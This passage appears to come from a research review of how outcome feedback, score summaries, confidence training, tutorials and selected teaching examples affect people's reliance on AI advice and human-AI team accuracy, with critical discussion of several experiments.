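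Heydari assumed that people who follow the AI learn nothing about the problems it fails, and that a team always keeps a correct answer when either the person or the AI has one. Real differences are probably smaller, since people learn something from seeing an AI fail and sometimes abandon correct answers. But the difference in the example arises without anyone losing skill, because the two people learned different things.

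*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) suggests another way a more accurate AI might teach people less. People who have always found an assistant to be right have good reason to copy its answers without checking them. According to the theory, checking is how people learn to judge for themselves, so they may learn less from this assistant than from one they know makes mistakes, even if a correct explanation follows every answer.

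Changes in skill also make it harder to judge whether a team is improving. In an example from Heydari, a person's accuracy with AI help falls from 90% to 85%, while their accuracy without it falls from 80% to 70%. The benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though the person does worse both with and without it.

### Delayed, noisy and missing answers

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing, late or misleading. Most experiments that give people feedback on an AI are kind. Biswas and colleagues showed the correct answer after every case so that they could tell whether people were reacting to the AI's performance or to their own uncertainty about the task. They note that people can check an AI's work fairly easily in some real applications,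 for example by running code it has written. But a doctor who treats a patient to prevent a predicted illness may never know whether the prediction was right.

People who can't see the correct answers may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, but the rate of agreement doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. If a person answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on 66% of the questions. They would agree just as often if the AI were the one with 90% accuracy and the person had 70%.

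Noise in the feedback does less damage if it affects the person and the AI equally. Suppose the "correct" answer to a yes-or-no question is itself wrong 10% of the time, at random. On type A in the A/B example, the person would appear to be right on 82% of cases instead of 90%, and the AI on 66% instead of 70%. The person still looks better, but detecting the difference takes about 114 cases instead of about 59. More cases won't help if the errors favor one party. For example, if the official answer comes from a colleague who makes the same mistakes as the person, the person will look more accurate than they are.

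Delay alone would hinder an ideal learner with a perfect memory only if the AI changed before the results came in. Delay causes more trouble when a single late result depends on many earlier decisions, because people then have to work out which decision was responsible. If several AI systems were involved, people also have to work out which one gave bad advice.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game. The 26 participants each played six games with two AI advisers trained by reinforcement learning. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense and the other how many for attack, and participants then made their own choice. They saw a final score at the end of each game.

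Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defense and less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent out defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, however, many players kept the same approach to defense and delayed their attack. In effect, they moved away from the attack adviser's usual advice to attack early, even though the defense adviser's advice was hurting their scores more. After very bad games, they also tended to use more aircraft for defense.

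Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. They inferred this from how participants changed their play, but some may have held back their attack simply to keep aircraft in reserve. No group got immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment can't show that delay caused the problem. The scoreboard was also visible throughout the game, so the feedback was not entirely delayed.

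It is also unclear whether an ideal learner would have done much better. Each participant saw only six final scores, and any score below zero appeared as zero, which hid how heavy a loss was. The games varied in difficulty, and the advisers were well trained for the medium and hard games but poorly trained for the easy ones. A low score could reflect a strong enemy, bad advice from either adviser or the participant's own choices, and six scores are too few to separate these explanations.

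## Experiments that show people the right answer after each case

The players in the naval game had only six final scores to learn from. With outcome feedback, people see the correct answer after every case, so they can track how often they are right. If they also see the AI's answers, they can track how often it is right.

Fügener and colleagues tested whether feedback after each image improves delegation. People in their main experiments got no feedback and delegated poorly, mostly because they misjudged which images they could classify. In February 2021, the researchers repeated the task with 289 people on Mechanical Turk. After each of the 100 images, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw their own answer, the network's answer and the correct label.

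| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.4% | 54.4% |
| Images delegated, average | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| Images delegated, median | 1% | 1% |

Neither accuracy nor delegation differed significantly between the groups. Feedback didn't improve people's knowledge of their own ability either. People who received it got almost half of the images wrong, yet they were about as certain as people who received none. In both groups, certainty varied with difficulty only on the easier images. On the harder ones, it averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 out of 4, whether 20% or 60% of people could classify the image correctly.

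Participants had enough evidence to notice that the network was better. By the formula in the previous section, it takes about 63 images to distinguish a person with 54% accuracy from a network with 77% accuracy, and participants knew the network's overall accuracy before they started. Someone who delegated every image would have earned $3.85 for correct answers, compared with about $2.70 for the average participant. Learning which images to delegate is harder, because people learn little about the next photograph from a mistake on one unless they recognise both as the same type of case, such as two similar breeds of dog.

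The experiment has serious limits, however. Participants were much less accurate than people who did the same task in 2018, who averaged 74%. Fügener and colleagues link this to a general decline in the quality of work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. The lowest score in each group was 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. Some participants probably paid too little attention to learn from the feedback. At least half of each group delegated one image or none, so their delegation provides little evidence of what they learned.

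Scores also varied so much that the true effect of feedback on accuracy could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6. The averages cover all 100 images, which would dilute any improvement towards the end. The result is good evidence that feedback did not greatly change how these workers delegated, but weak evidence that attentive people can't learn from it.

### Reliable and unreliable chatbots

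Feedback had a much larger effect when the AI's record was extreme. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The students then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and could change their answers.

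The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The researchers measured how often it changed the student's mind.

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the final conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of, and the assistant was correct about half the time. The third experiment assigned feedback at random. Its final conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.

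| Final question | Feedback | Persuaded by helpful assistant | By mixed assistant | By unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student confident | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied much more on an assistant that had been right than on one that had been wrong, while the assistant's record made no significant difference for students who got none. The third experiment is stronger evidence than the first two because those took place at different times, and their students may have differed.

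Students seem to have learned mainly from errors. They relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and in the first experiment their reliance fell as they saw it make mistakes. In the first conversation of a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase, but after two right answers and two wrong ones it persuaded only 55%. A human adviser's record mattered much less. Human advisers persuaded 51% after four correct answers and 45% after a mixed record. This may be because people expect software to be more consistent than a person, or because the human advisers explained even correct answers badly.

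Jones and colleagues describe the students' adjustment as far from perfect, since 61% of those who were unsure still gave way to an assistant that had been wrong four times. But four cases are not much evidence. Suppose a student initially believes that the assistant is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it answer 10 cases. Under the beta-binomial model, four errors should lower this estimate to 8/14, or 57%. The students' confidence ratings imply that they thought their own answers to the final question were about 60% likely to be right. Because these figures are so close, giving way about half the time would be reasonable.

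Students also learned only how often the assistant was right, not when. In the third experiment, when a helpful assistant was wrong, it talked 67% of students out of a correct answer if they had received feedback, but only 38% if they had not, even though the feedback was accurate. The experiments gave students little chance to learn more, because nothing about a question indicated whether the assistant would get it right. Feedback had a similar effect on reliance among other students in the third experiment, who saw a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation. This also suggests that students were learning a general success rate.

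For the same reason, these experiments can't show whether feedback improves joint accuracy. In the first experiment, students answered 51% of the final questions correctly before the conversation and 47% afterwards, but the assistant's record did not predict whether it would be right in that conversation.

Students who got no feedback still noticed some errors. When they disagreed with the assistant in the second experiment's early conversations, the helpful one changed their minds 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. On a 1-to-7 scale of how often the assistant had been wrong, they later rated the helpful one 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. Yet they followed both equally in the final conversation, so they could reject an assistant's weak argument without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

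Feedback could also have taught students to judge their own answers better. They were often overconfident, as 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Half of the early conversations dealt with such confident mistakes. But the researchers collected all the confidence ratings on students' unaided answers before giving any feedback, so we don't know whether the students' judgment of their own answers improved.

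The students also had no financial reason to be accurate, and the assistant argued for answers it had been assigned. An ordinary AI system's errors are usually unintended and less consistent, so people may need many more cases to notice them.

### Trust in the AI and confidence in oneself

An older experiment measured people's views of both themselves and the AI. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 engineering and social science students to act as quality inspectors. The students used the lengths of vertical bars in pictures to decide whether a product was faulty. They first worked alone, then with a simulated alarm system that showed a red or green cue. The system was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the others.

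All the students practised with feedback, on 60 pictures alone and 80 with the system. In the main part of the experiment, half continued to get feedback and half did not. The "no feedback" group already knew something about how well they and the system performed, so the experiment tests only whether further feedback helps.

After practice, students who had used the better system rated their trust in it at 3.35 out of 5. This was not significantly different from the average student's confidence in their own decisions, 3.48, although the system was clearly more accurate. Students who had used the weaker system rated their trust in it at 2.53, lower than their confidence in themselves. These comparisons are only suggestive, because being "very confident" in a decision and trusting a system "very much" may not imply the same probability of being right.

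Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity, or d′, which is how well someone tells faulty products from intact ones regardless of any general tendency to say "faulty". The students' average sensitivity was 1.79 when they worked alone, compared with 2.6 for the better system and 1.05 for the weaker one. The percentages below are approximate conversions to accuracy, which assume that people miss faulty products as often as they reject intact ones.

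| | With the better system | With the weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 90% | 70% |
| Student alone | 81% | 81% |
| Together, no further feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Together, further feedback | 89% | 79% |

Further feedback helped students use the better system, but they still did not beat it. With the weaker system, they did worse than they had alone, and feedback made no difference.

Wiczorek and Meyer argue that students with the weaker system should have ignored it, but in principle they could have gained from it. If the system's errors were unrelated to which pictures students found difficult, a student who followed the cue only on close calls could have reached about 84% accuracy. An ideal user of the better system could have reached about 92%. The students with the weaker system therefore lost accuracy because they gave its cue too much weight or used it on the wrong pictures.

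It is unclear which beliefs led to the improvement with the better system. Students trusted the system about as much with further feedback (3.4) as without (3.3). They were more confident with further feedback (4.0 compared with 3.2), but they were rating their confidence in decisions made with the system's help. Some may have become more confident in their own ability, while others may have recognised that they did well because they followed the system.

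Students also did not seem to choose between themselves and the system by comparing their self-confidence with their trust in it. Those who trusted the system more after practice followed its green cues more closely, with a correlation of 0.31, but self-confidence did not predict how much students used the system. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students saw the task as teamwork and wanted both partners to contribute.

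Trust can also stay the same while an AI's accuracy changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people on Mechanical Turk judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. An automated assistant made a recommendation for each of 300 images, and people saw the correct answer after each decision. The assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group, by 10 percentage points every 50 images, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

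Participants rated their trust in the assistant and their confidence in themselves after every 10 images. Neither rating changed significantly over the experiment. The group that started with an accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than a coin toss.

A single change of 10 points is hard to notice in 50 images, but the total change was large. Someone who averaged all the results they had seen would have raised their estimate of the system's accuracy from 50% to 75% in the first group and lowered it from 100% to 75% in the second. Participants' ratings did not show even this slow adjustment, but participants were rating their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system" rather than estimating how often it was right.

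People's accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, particularly in the group that started with an accurate assistant, so they evidently kept following it to some extent. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback may have stabilised trust, because trust declined in earlier research that gave people no feedback. Everyone in their experiment got feedback, so their explanation relies on a comparison with those earlier experiments.

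### Reacting to single mistakes

Feedback can also lead people to abandon a good source of advice. *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) found that people who received outcome feedback gave up a useful but imperfect decision rule more often than people who received none. In other experiments on predicting uncertain outcomes, outcome feedback made people less consistent and therefore less accurate.

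The likely reason is that even the best available rule is often wrong when outcomes are partly random, and people who see its errors have more reason to try to predict them than people who don't. Suppose the best possible rule for a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time. People who always follow it will also be right 70% of the time. People who try to predict its errors, and so go against it on a random 30% of cases, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

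Feedback does not always reduce reliance on an imperfect adviser, though. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) describes two online experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then went through the couples again, saw the predictions of a machine-learning model that was better than people at this task, and could revise their own. The last ten predictions counted.

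The researchers randomly varied whether participants learned what had actually happened after each revised prediction. They also varied whether participants saw which factors mattered most to the model in general, which mattered most for that couple, or neither. They measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

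If someone first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and then changes to 50%, the weight is 0.5. Changing to 70% instead goes past the AI's estimate and gives a weight of 1.5, while changing to 30% moves away from it and gives −0.5.

Outcome feedback increased the weight of advice in both experiments, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.16 to 0.44 and 0.10 to 0.44. Information about how the model worked had no reliable effect. Yet feedback improved accuracy only slightly, even though the model was more accurate than the participants. This seems to be because it led people to overshoot the AI's prediction in some cases and contradict it in others. Someone who does both equally often can have the same average weight of advice as someone who always moves halfway towards the AI's prediction, but their predictions will be much more erratic.

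In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues also looked at how people's reliance on the AI changed from one couple to the next. When people adopted the AI's advice and then found that their own first prediction had been closer to the outcome, they relied on the AI much less afterwards and often went against it.

For predictions like these, a single outcome often doesn't reveal who was right, so it may not justify such reactions. Suppose a person gives a couple a 45% chance of wanting a second date, the AI gives them 30%, and they do want one. The person's prediction was closer to the outcome, but if 30% of similar couples want a second date, the AI's was exactly right, and the person's will still look better in 30% of such cases. People need to compare many predictions with outcomes to tell whether they or the AI predict better, and these participants saw a dozen at most.

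The change Ahn and colleagues found was therefore in the opposite direction from the one Arkes and colleagues found, but in both cases people may have read too much into individual outcomes. Higher average reliance does not show that people learned when the AI was likely to be right.

### When feedback makes confidence informative

The clearest evidence that feedback can help people judge their own accuracy comes from a task without an AI adviser. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Each participant judged 17 pairs, not counting attention checks, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right.

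| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 52.0% to 58.7% | 62.4% to 67.8% |
| Average confidence | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Without feedback, people were more likely to be wrong the more confident they were, and they were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. With feedback, more confident answers tended to be right more often, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger, since the slopes relating confidence to accuracy differ by about 3.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is unlikely to be chance.

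Feedback seems to have taught people to stop relying on misleading signs rather than simply making them less confident, since average confidence was almost identical with and without it. People without feedback tended to assume that the more readable text was by a person and that AI text would be static and formal. Some of them were wrong far more often than chance, probably because they applied a mistaken rule throughout. People who got feedback relied less on these assumptions, and their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair.

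This may also explain why feedback helped here but not with Fügener and colleagues' images. A mistaken belief about AI writing affects many pairs of texts, so correcting it once improves later judgments. If people misclassify one photograph because the object is partly hidden and another because they don't know the breed of dog, correcting one mistake won't help with the other. But the participants also differed. Many in the text experiment were students or volunteers from a university's research pool who had passed every attention check.

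Milička and colleagues' participants learned to recognise AI writing, which is different from learning when to rely on an AI. But they also got better at judging when their own answers were right, and people need that ability to decide what to delegate. Someone who is usually wrong when confident will keep the cases they should hand over to the AI.

### Learning from an AI and learning about it

When people do better after working with an AI for a while, they may have become better at the task or better at using the AI. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) calls the first "learning from AI", which improves the decisions people make on their own, and the second "learning about AI", which improves how well they weigh its advice.

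In the A/B example, someone who learns about the AI will delegate the B cases, and joint accuracy will be 85%. Someone who learns from the AI until they are right on 80% of B cases will reach 85% without help. Only the second person would keep that accuracy if the AI became unavailable. If that person kept improving, they would become more accurate than the AI on both types, and delegating B cases would no longer help.

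To separate the two kinds of learning, Jiang and colleagues had 288 people predict house prices with the help of machine-learning models. Some models were black boxes, while others were transparent models of varying complexity that let people see the rules behind their predictions.

Transparent models, especially those that used few factors, helped people learn from the AI and make better predictions on their own afterward. Black-box and more complex transparent models were better for learning about the AI, because people were less likely to discount good advice from them. This may be because people who can follow a model's reasoning find more reasons to disagree with it.

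The best design also depended on the person's initial ability. Less able people gained most from a transparent model of moderate complexity, which supported both kinds of learning. More able people had less to learn about the task and were more inclined to discount the AI's advice, so they did best with a black box, which made them discount it less.

Milička and colleagues' participants became better at the task, while Jones and colleagues' students changed how much they relied on the assistant. Wiczorek and Meyer's students probably changed their reliance too, since those who got feedback while working alone were no more accurate than those who didn't. Such a change can still fall short of complementarity awareness, because a person can discount an AI's advice less in general without knowing which cases it handles better than they do.

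### Comparing studies with and without feedback

The experiments described so far use very different tasks, and several did not test whether the person and the AI together beat the better of the two working alone. Berger and colleagues examined this across the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only ten of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and those conditions provided 98 of the 370 effect sizes. No study in the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

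Their analysis, revised in August 2026, estimates synergy in standard deviations. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability under the statistical model.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

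The differences do not exactly match the other columns because the researchers calculated them from the full range of estimates.

Synergy was negative without feedback and positive with it, but both estimates with feedback are compatible with no synergy or a loss. Across all studies, the evidence that feedback made a difference was weak, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if it did as if it didn't. For studies with explanations, the evidence was strong, with a ratio of 21. Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback mattered in studies without explanations. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check whether the AI is reliable.

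This is plausible because people may see from an explanation what an error looks like, but can recognise it as an error only if they see the correct answer. However, the positive estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes in only four papers.

One of these, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave feedback in every condition but explanations in only some, which allows a more direct comparison. Explanations did not increase the teams' advantage over the human or the AI alone, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and information about the model, and neither had more than a small effect on accuracy.

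Berger and colleagues state that their results are correlational. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, participants or AI systems, and any of these could have produced the higher synergy. At least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which deliberately used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Similar accuracy makes synergy easier to achieve, even if people learn nothing from feedback.

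To check for such explanations, Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. Feedback was associated with higher synergy every time. But they added these characteristics one at a time, and the check can't account for differences that nobody recorded. With only ten papers in the feedback group, a few unusual ones could also strongly affect the result.

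The analysis could also underestimate what people learn, because most papers report only average performance over a whole experiment. In three data sets that recorded every trial, Berger and colleagues found that people followed a better AI more closely over time only when the available information helped them tell good advice from bad.

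## Score comparisons, confidence training and lessons about errors

People who see the correct answer after each case still have to keep score and work out for themselves where the AI fails. A teacher with records of their answers and the AI's can do much of this work in advance. The teacher can show people how their scores compare with the AI's, train them to state their confidence accurately, or describe the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

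### Comparing scores on easy and hard cases

In experiments published in 2022, psychology students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, with help from a simulated algorithm. Most students could easily see the direction when 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, but students did barely better than chance when only 1% or 2% did. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on easy and hard cases alike, and the students knew its accuracy. The best strategy was therefore to follow it only on the hard cases.

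Two preliminary experiments displayed the recommendations automatically. In one, 32 students judged dots, and in the other, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal. All had practised on easy cases with feedback but got none afterwards. They were right on about 90% of easy cases, so they must have overruled most of the wrong recommendations. On hard cases, the recommendations raised accuracy by 4 points for dots and 13 points for mammograms. Even so, students reached only about 60%, whereas always following the algorithm would have given them 70%.

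In a larger experiment, 162 students had to ask for each recommendation and wait a second for it. Some had practised only on easy dots and others on both easy and hard ones. After each block of 80 cases, about half of the students saw separate scores for their easy and hard cases.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 70% | 70% |
| Students alone, in practice | 94% | 53% |
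| Students who could ask the algorithm | 95% | 61% |
| Share of cases on which they asked: practised on easy cases only | 8% | 30% |
| Share of cases on which they asked: practised on both | 8% | 40% |

Students with access to the algorithm averaged 78% across easy and hard cases. Judging by their practice scores, they would have averaged about 74% alone, and 82.5% if they had asked the algorithm on every hard case and no easy ones. So they scored higher than either they or the algorithm would have alone, and achieved about half of the possible gain. The benefit may have been smaller, because they were right on 59% of the hard cases they chose to answer without help. Some may have improved at the task or kept the clearer cases for themselves.

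Practice on hard cases had a more consistent effect than the score summaries, which made no difference on average. Students who had practised on both kinds of case asked slightly more often if they saw summaries (27% of all cases compared with 21%), but the difference was not significant. Those who had practised only on easy cases asked less often if they saw summaries (15% compared with 24%). They may have used the scores to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm. Everyone had seen a summary after practice, so the experiment tested only whether further summaries helped.

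In a final experiment, all 65 students practised on both kinds of case and saw the algorithm's score next to their own after each block. Half also learned the best strategy in advance, and saw after each block how much they would have gained or lost by following it. These students asked on 56% of hard cases, compared with 47% for the others, and were right on 65% of them, compared with 63%. Neither difference was significant. Students who knew the strategy did score above 65% on hard cases in more blocks (4.2 out of six, compared with 3.3), but the researchers made this comparison only after finding no effect in the main ones.

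Students used the algorithm selectively in every condition, including those without summaries, so comparing scores can't be the main reason they did so. The task made the right policy easy to find. Students were about 25 points better than the algorithm on easy cases and 17 points worse on hard ones, and they could immediately see which kind they were facing. They also knew that the algorithm was equally accurate on both, so they only had to learn how accurate they were themselves.

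Most AI users have less information. A stated average accuracy is enough if the AI's accuracy doesn't vary much from case to case, but it can mislead if the AI does poorly on the same cases as the person, as Q's second AI did in the earlier example.

Knowing the algorithm's accuracy may also have kept students from overreacting to its mistakes. Among 73 students who asked for help on an easy case early in the test, those who saw more wrong recommendations did not later ask for help less often on hard cases. This differs from the findings on algorithm aversion. But every student knew the algorithm was 70% accurate, so there was no comparison group without that information.

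### Training people's confidence

A teacher can also try to improve people's sense of when they are right, without comparing them with an AI. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with 241 people recruited online. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made ten predictions as a warm-up and then another 20, rating their confidence in each from 50% to 100%. No AI was involved at this stage.

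One group had to think of reasons why each prediction might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another group bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. A third group made 20 extra predictions beforehand. After each one, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. At the end, they saw their overall accuracy next to their average confidence, and a chart of how often they had been right at each of five levels of confidence.

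| Training | People | More accurate than the untrained group | Lower calibration error than the untrained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for being wrong | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Betting | 67 | Yes | No |
| Feedback on confidence | 55 | Yes | Yes |

The 62 untrained participants rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the first and third groups rated theirs, although the untrained participants' confidence was less accurate. Thinking of reasons for being wrong was more mentally demanding than the other methods.

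Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because the stakes were too low, as the 200 coins each person started with were worth only $1. The rules of the bet may be a better explanation. A winning bet paid as much as a losing bet cost, so the expected profit from betting *b* coins with a probability *p* of being right is

expected profit = b × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. Someone who wanted as many coins as possible should therefore have bet the maximum on every prediction that was better than a guess. The bets did not reward people for distinguishing predictions they were 55% sure of from those they were 95% sure of.

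The feedback on confidence also had flaws, so it is perhaps surprising that it helped. It treated any confident mistake as overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated person who is 80% confident should be wrong a fifth of the time. Similarly, if 60% counts as low confidence, that person would be labeled "underconfident" on 60% of the predictions they made at that level. The chart also divided 20 predictions among five levels, or about four each, which is too few to measure calibration reliably.

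Ma and colleagues then tested whether this feedback helps people work with an AI. They gave it to 57 people and not to another 60. For each of 20 cases, participants then made a prediction, saw the prediction and confidence of a simple statistical model (logistic regression), and made a final decision. The model was right on 15 of the cases.

The trained group had a lower calibration error than the untrained group and was more accurate both before and after seeing the model's advice. Trained participants were right on about 78% of cases before seeing the advice and slightly more afterwards, though the increase was not significant. The untrained group did not beat the model's 75% accuracy at either stage. When trained participants disagreed with the model, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was theirs or the model's. Training reduced under-reliance on the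 model but not over-reliance.

There is only weak evidence that better self-knowledge led people to use the model better. The trained group had practised on 20 extra cases with correct answers, so they may have just become better at predicting income. That alone could reduce under-reliance, which Ma and colleagues measured as the share of cases with correct advice on which the final decision was wrong. Suppose someone ignores the model completely, and practice raises their accuracy from 70% to 78% whether or not the model is right. Their under-reliance falls from 30% to 22%, although they still make no use of the advice.

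When people initially disagreed with the model, the trained group's final decisions were not significantly more accurate. An earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues with 94 people has a similar weakness. It found that people with higher calibration error had more under-reliance and over-reliance (correlations of 0.40 and 0.34), but people who are poor at a task will tend to score badly on all three measures.

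Practice may explain the higher accuracy, but perhaps all three methods also made people more careful, since people who bet or thought of reasons for being wrong became more accurate without seeing any correct answers. To separate these effects, researchers would need a group that practised on the same 20 cases with answers but received no feedback on their confidence.

The reason over-reliance stayed the same is also uncertain. The model was wrong on only five cases, so each person had few chances to show an improvement. Following the more confident party also works badly when the model's confidence is misleading, which sometimes happens even with a well-calibrated model. On the seven of 20 cases where the model was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, the trained group made more errors than the untrained group.

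### A tutorial for people who misjudge their scores

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, also tried to correct people's view of their own ability, but looked at overall scores rather than confidence in each answer. Their 249 participants answered two sets of six difficult multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help.

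Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions. For about half the participants, these served as a tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained any mistakes they made. Some also saw phrases highlighted to explain the AI's advice, but the highlights made no significant difference.

In the tutorial group, 87 people had misjudged their first score. They were off by 1.67 questions on average in the first set and by 1.14 in the second. The tutorial seemed to have opposite effects on how well they used the AI, depending on whether they had underestimated or overestimated themselves:

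| | Underestimated (37 people): before | After | Overestimated (50 people): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Final answers right after initially disagreeing with the AI | 68% | 44% | 27% | 41% |
| Wrong answers changed to the AI's right one | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Right answers kept against a wrong AI | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

The declines among people who had underestimated themselves were statistically significant, but the improvements among those who had overestimated themselves did not meet the strict threshold He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Across all 249 participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second set. He and colleagues suggest that the two effects cancelled out, and that people who learned they had done better than they thought may have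 come to feel superior to the AI or lost faith in it after seeing its mistakes.

A simpler possible explanation is regression to the mean. With only six questions, scores depend heavily on luck. Someone with a 57% chance of getting each question right, the average accuracy in the experiment, will typically score about 20 points above or below that. People who had a lucky first set were more likely to have underestimated their score, and people who had an unlucky one to have overestimated it. Both groups' scores should move back towards the average in the second set, with or without a tutorial, and the scores in the table follow this pattern.

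Luck could also explain why people's estimates became more accurate, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been exactly right. He and colleagues could have checked this by dividing the 125 people who had no tutorial in the same way and seeing whether their scores changed as much, but they report no such comparison. They report that changes in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the changes in accuracy among people who had overestimated themselves. But they define self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so anyone whose score rises will seem less overconfident even if their estimate stays the same.

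The tutorial may still have misled some participants. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, compared with a third of the other questions. A participant who concluded from the tutorial that the AI was right half the time would have relied on it too little afterwards.

### Teaching with selected examples

Neither confidence training nor the tutorial taught people which cases the AI gets wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach this with a few carefully chosen examples. They begin with a model of learning in which people start with their own rule, such as delegating when they feel unsure. After seeing an example, people apply its lesson to any new case that is similar enough, and otherwise keep to their original rule.

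The method then takes a set of past cases and marks each one according to whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. It calculates which example, together with the range of similar cases around it, would most reduce the team's errors if people learned from it as assumed. It adds that example to the lesson plan and repeats the search. The teacher can require that every case within an example's range calls for the same choice. With that condition, Mozannar and colleagues prove that

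loss with chosen examples ≤ (1 − 1/e) × loss with best examples + (1/e) × loss without teaching

Loss here is the total error of the person and AI together. Since 1 − 1/e is about 63%, the chosen examples achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would bring. The guarantee holds only if people generalize in this way. In a simulation with small photographs, a user who did so improved from 91% to 96% accuracy after four examples.

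To test the method on real people, Mozannar and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. Workers could answer a question themselves or delegate it to a simulated AI. The passages covered 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The 50 workers in the teaching group each studied nine examples. For each one, they

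- answered the question or delegated it;
- saw the correct answer and the AI's answer;
- compared two similar examples that called for opposite choices, and saw the most important words in related passages;
- wrote down a rule about when to use the AI.

They then answered 15 new questions with their own rules on screen but no feedback. Another 50 workers had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

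| | All questions | Answered themselves | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, AI's answers visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Teaching, AI's answers hidden | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Of these, 25 who wrote the right rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
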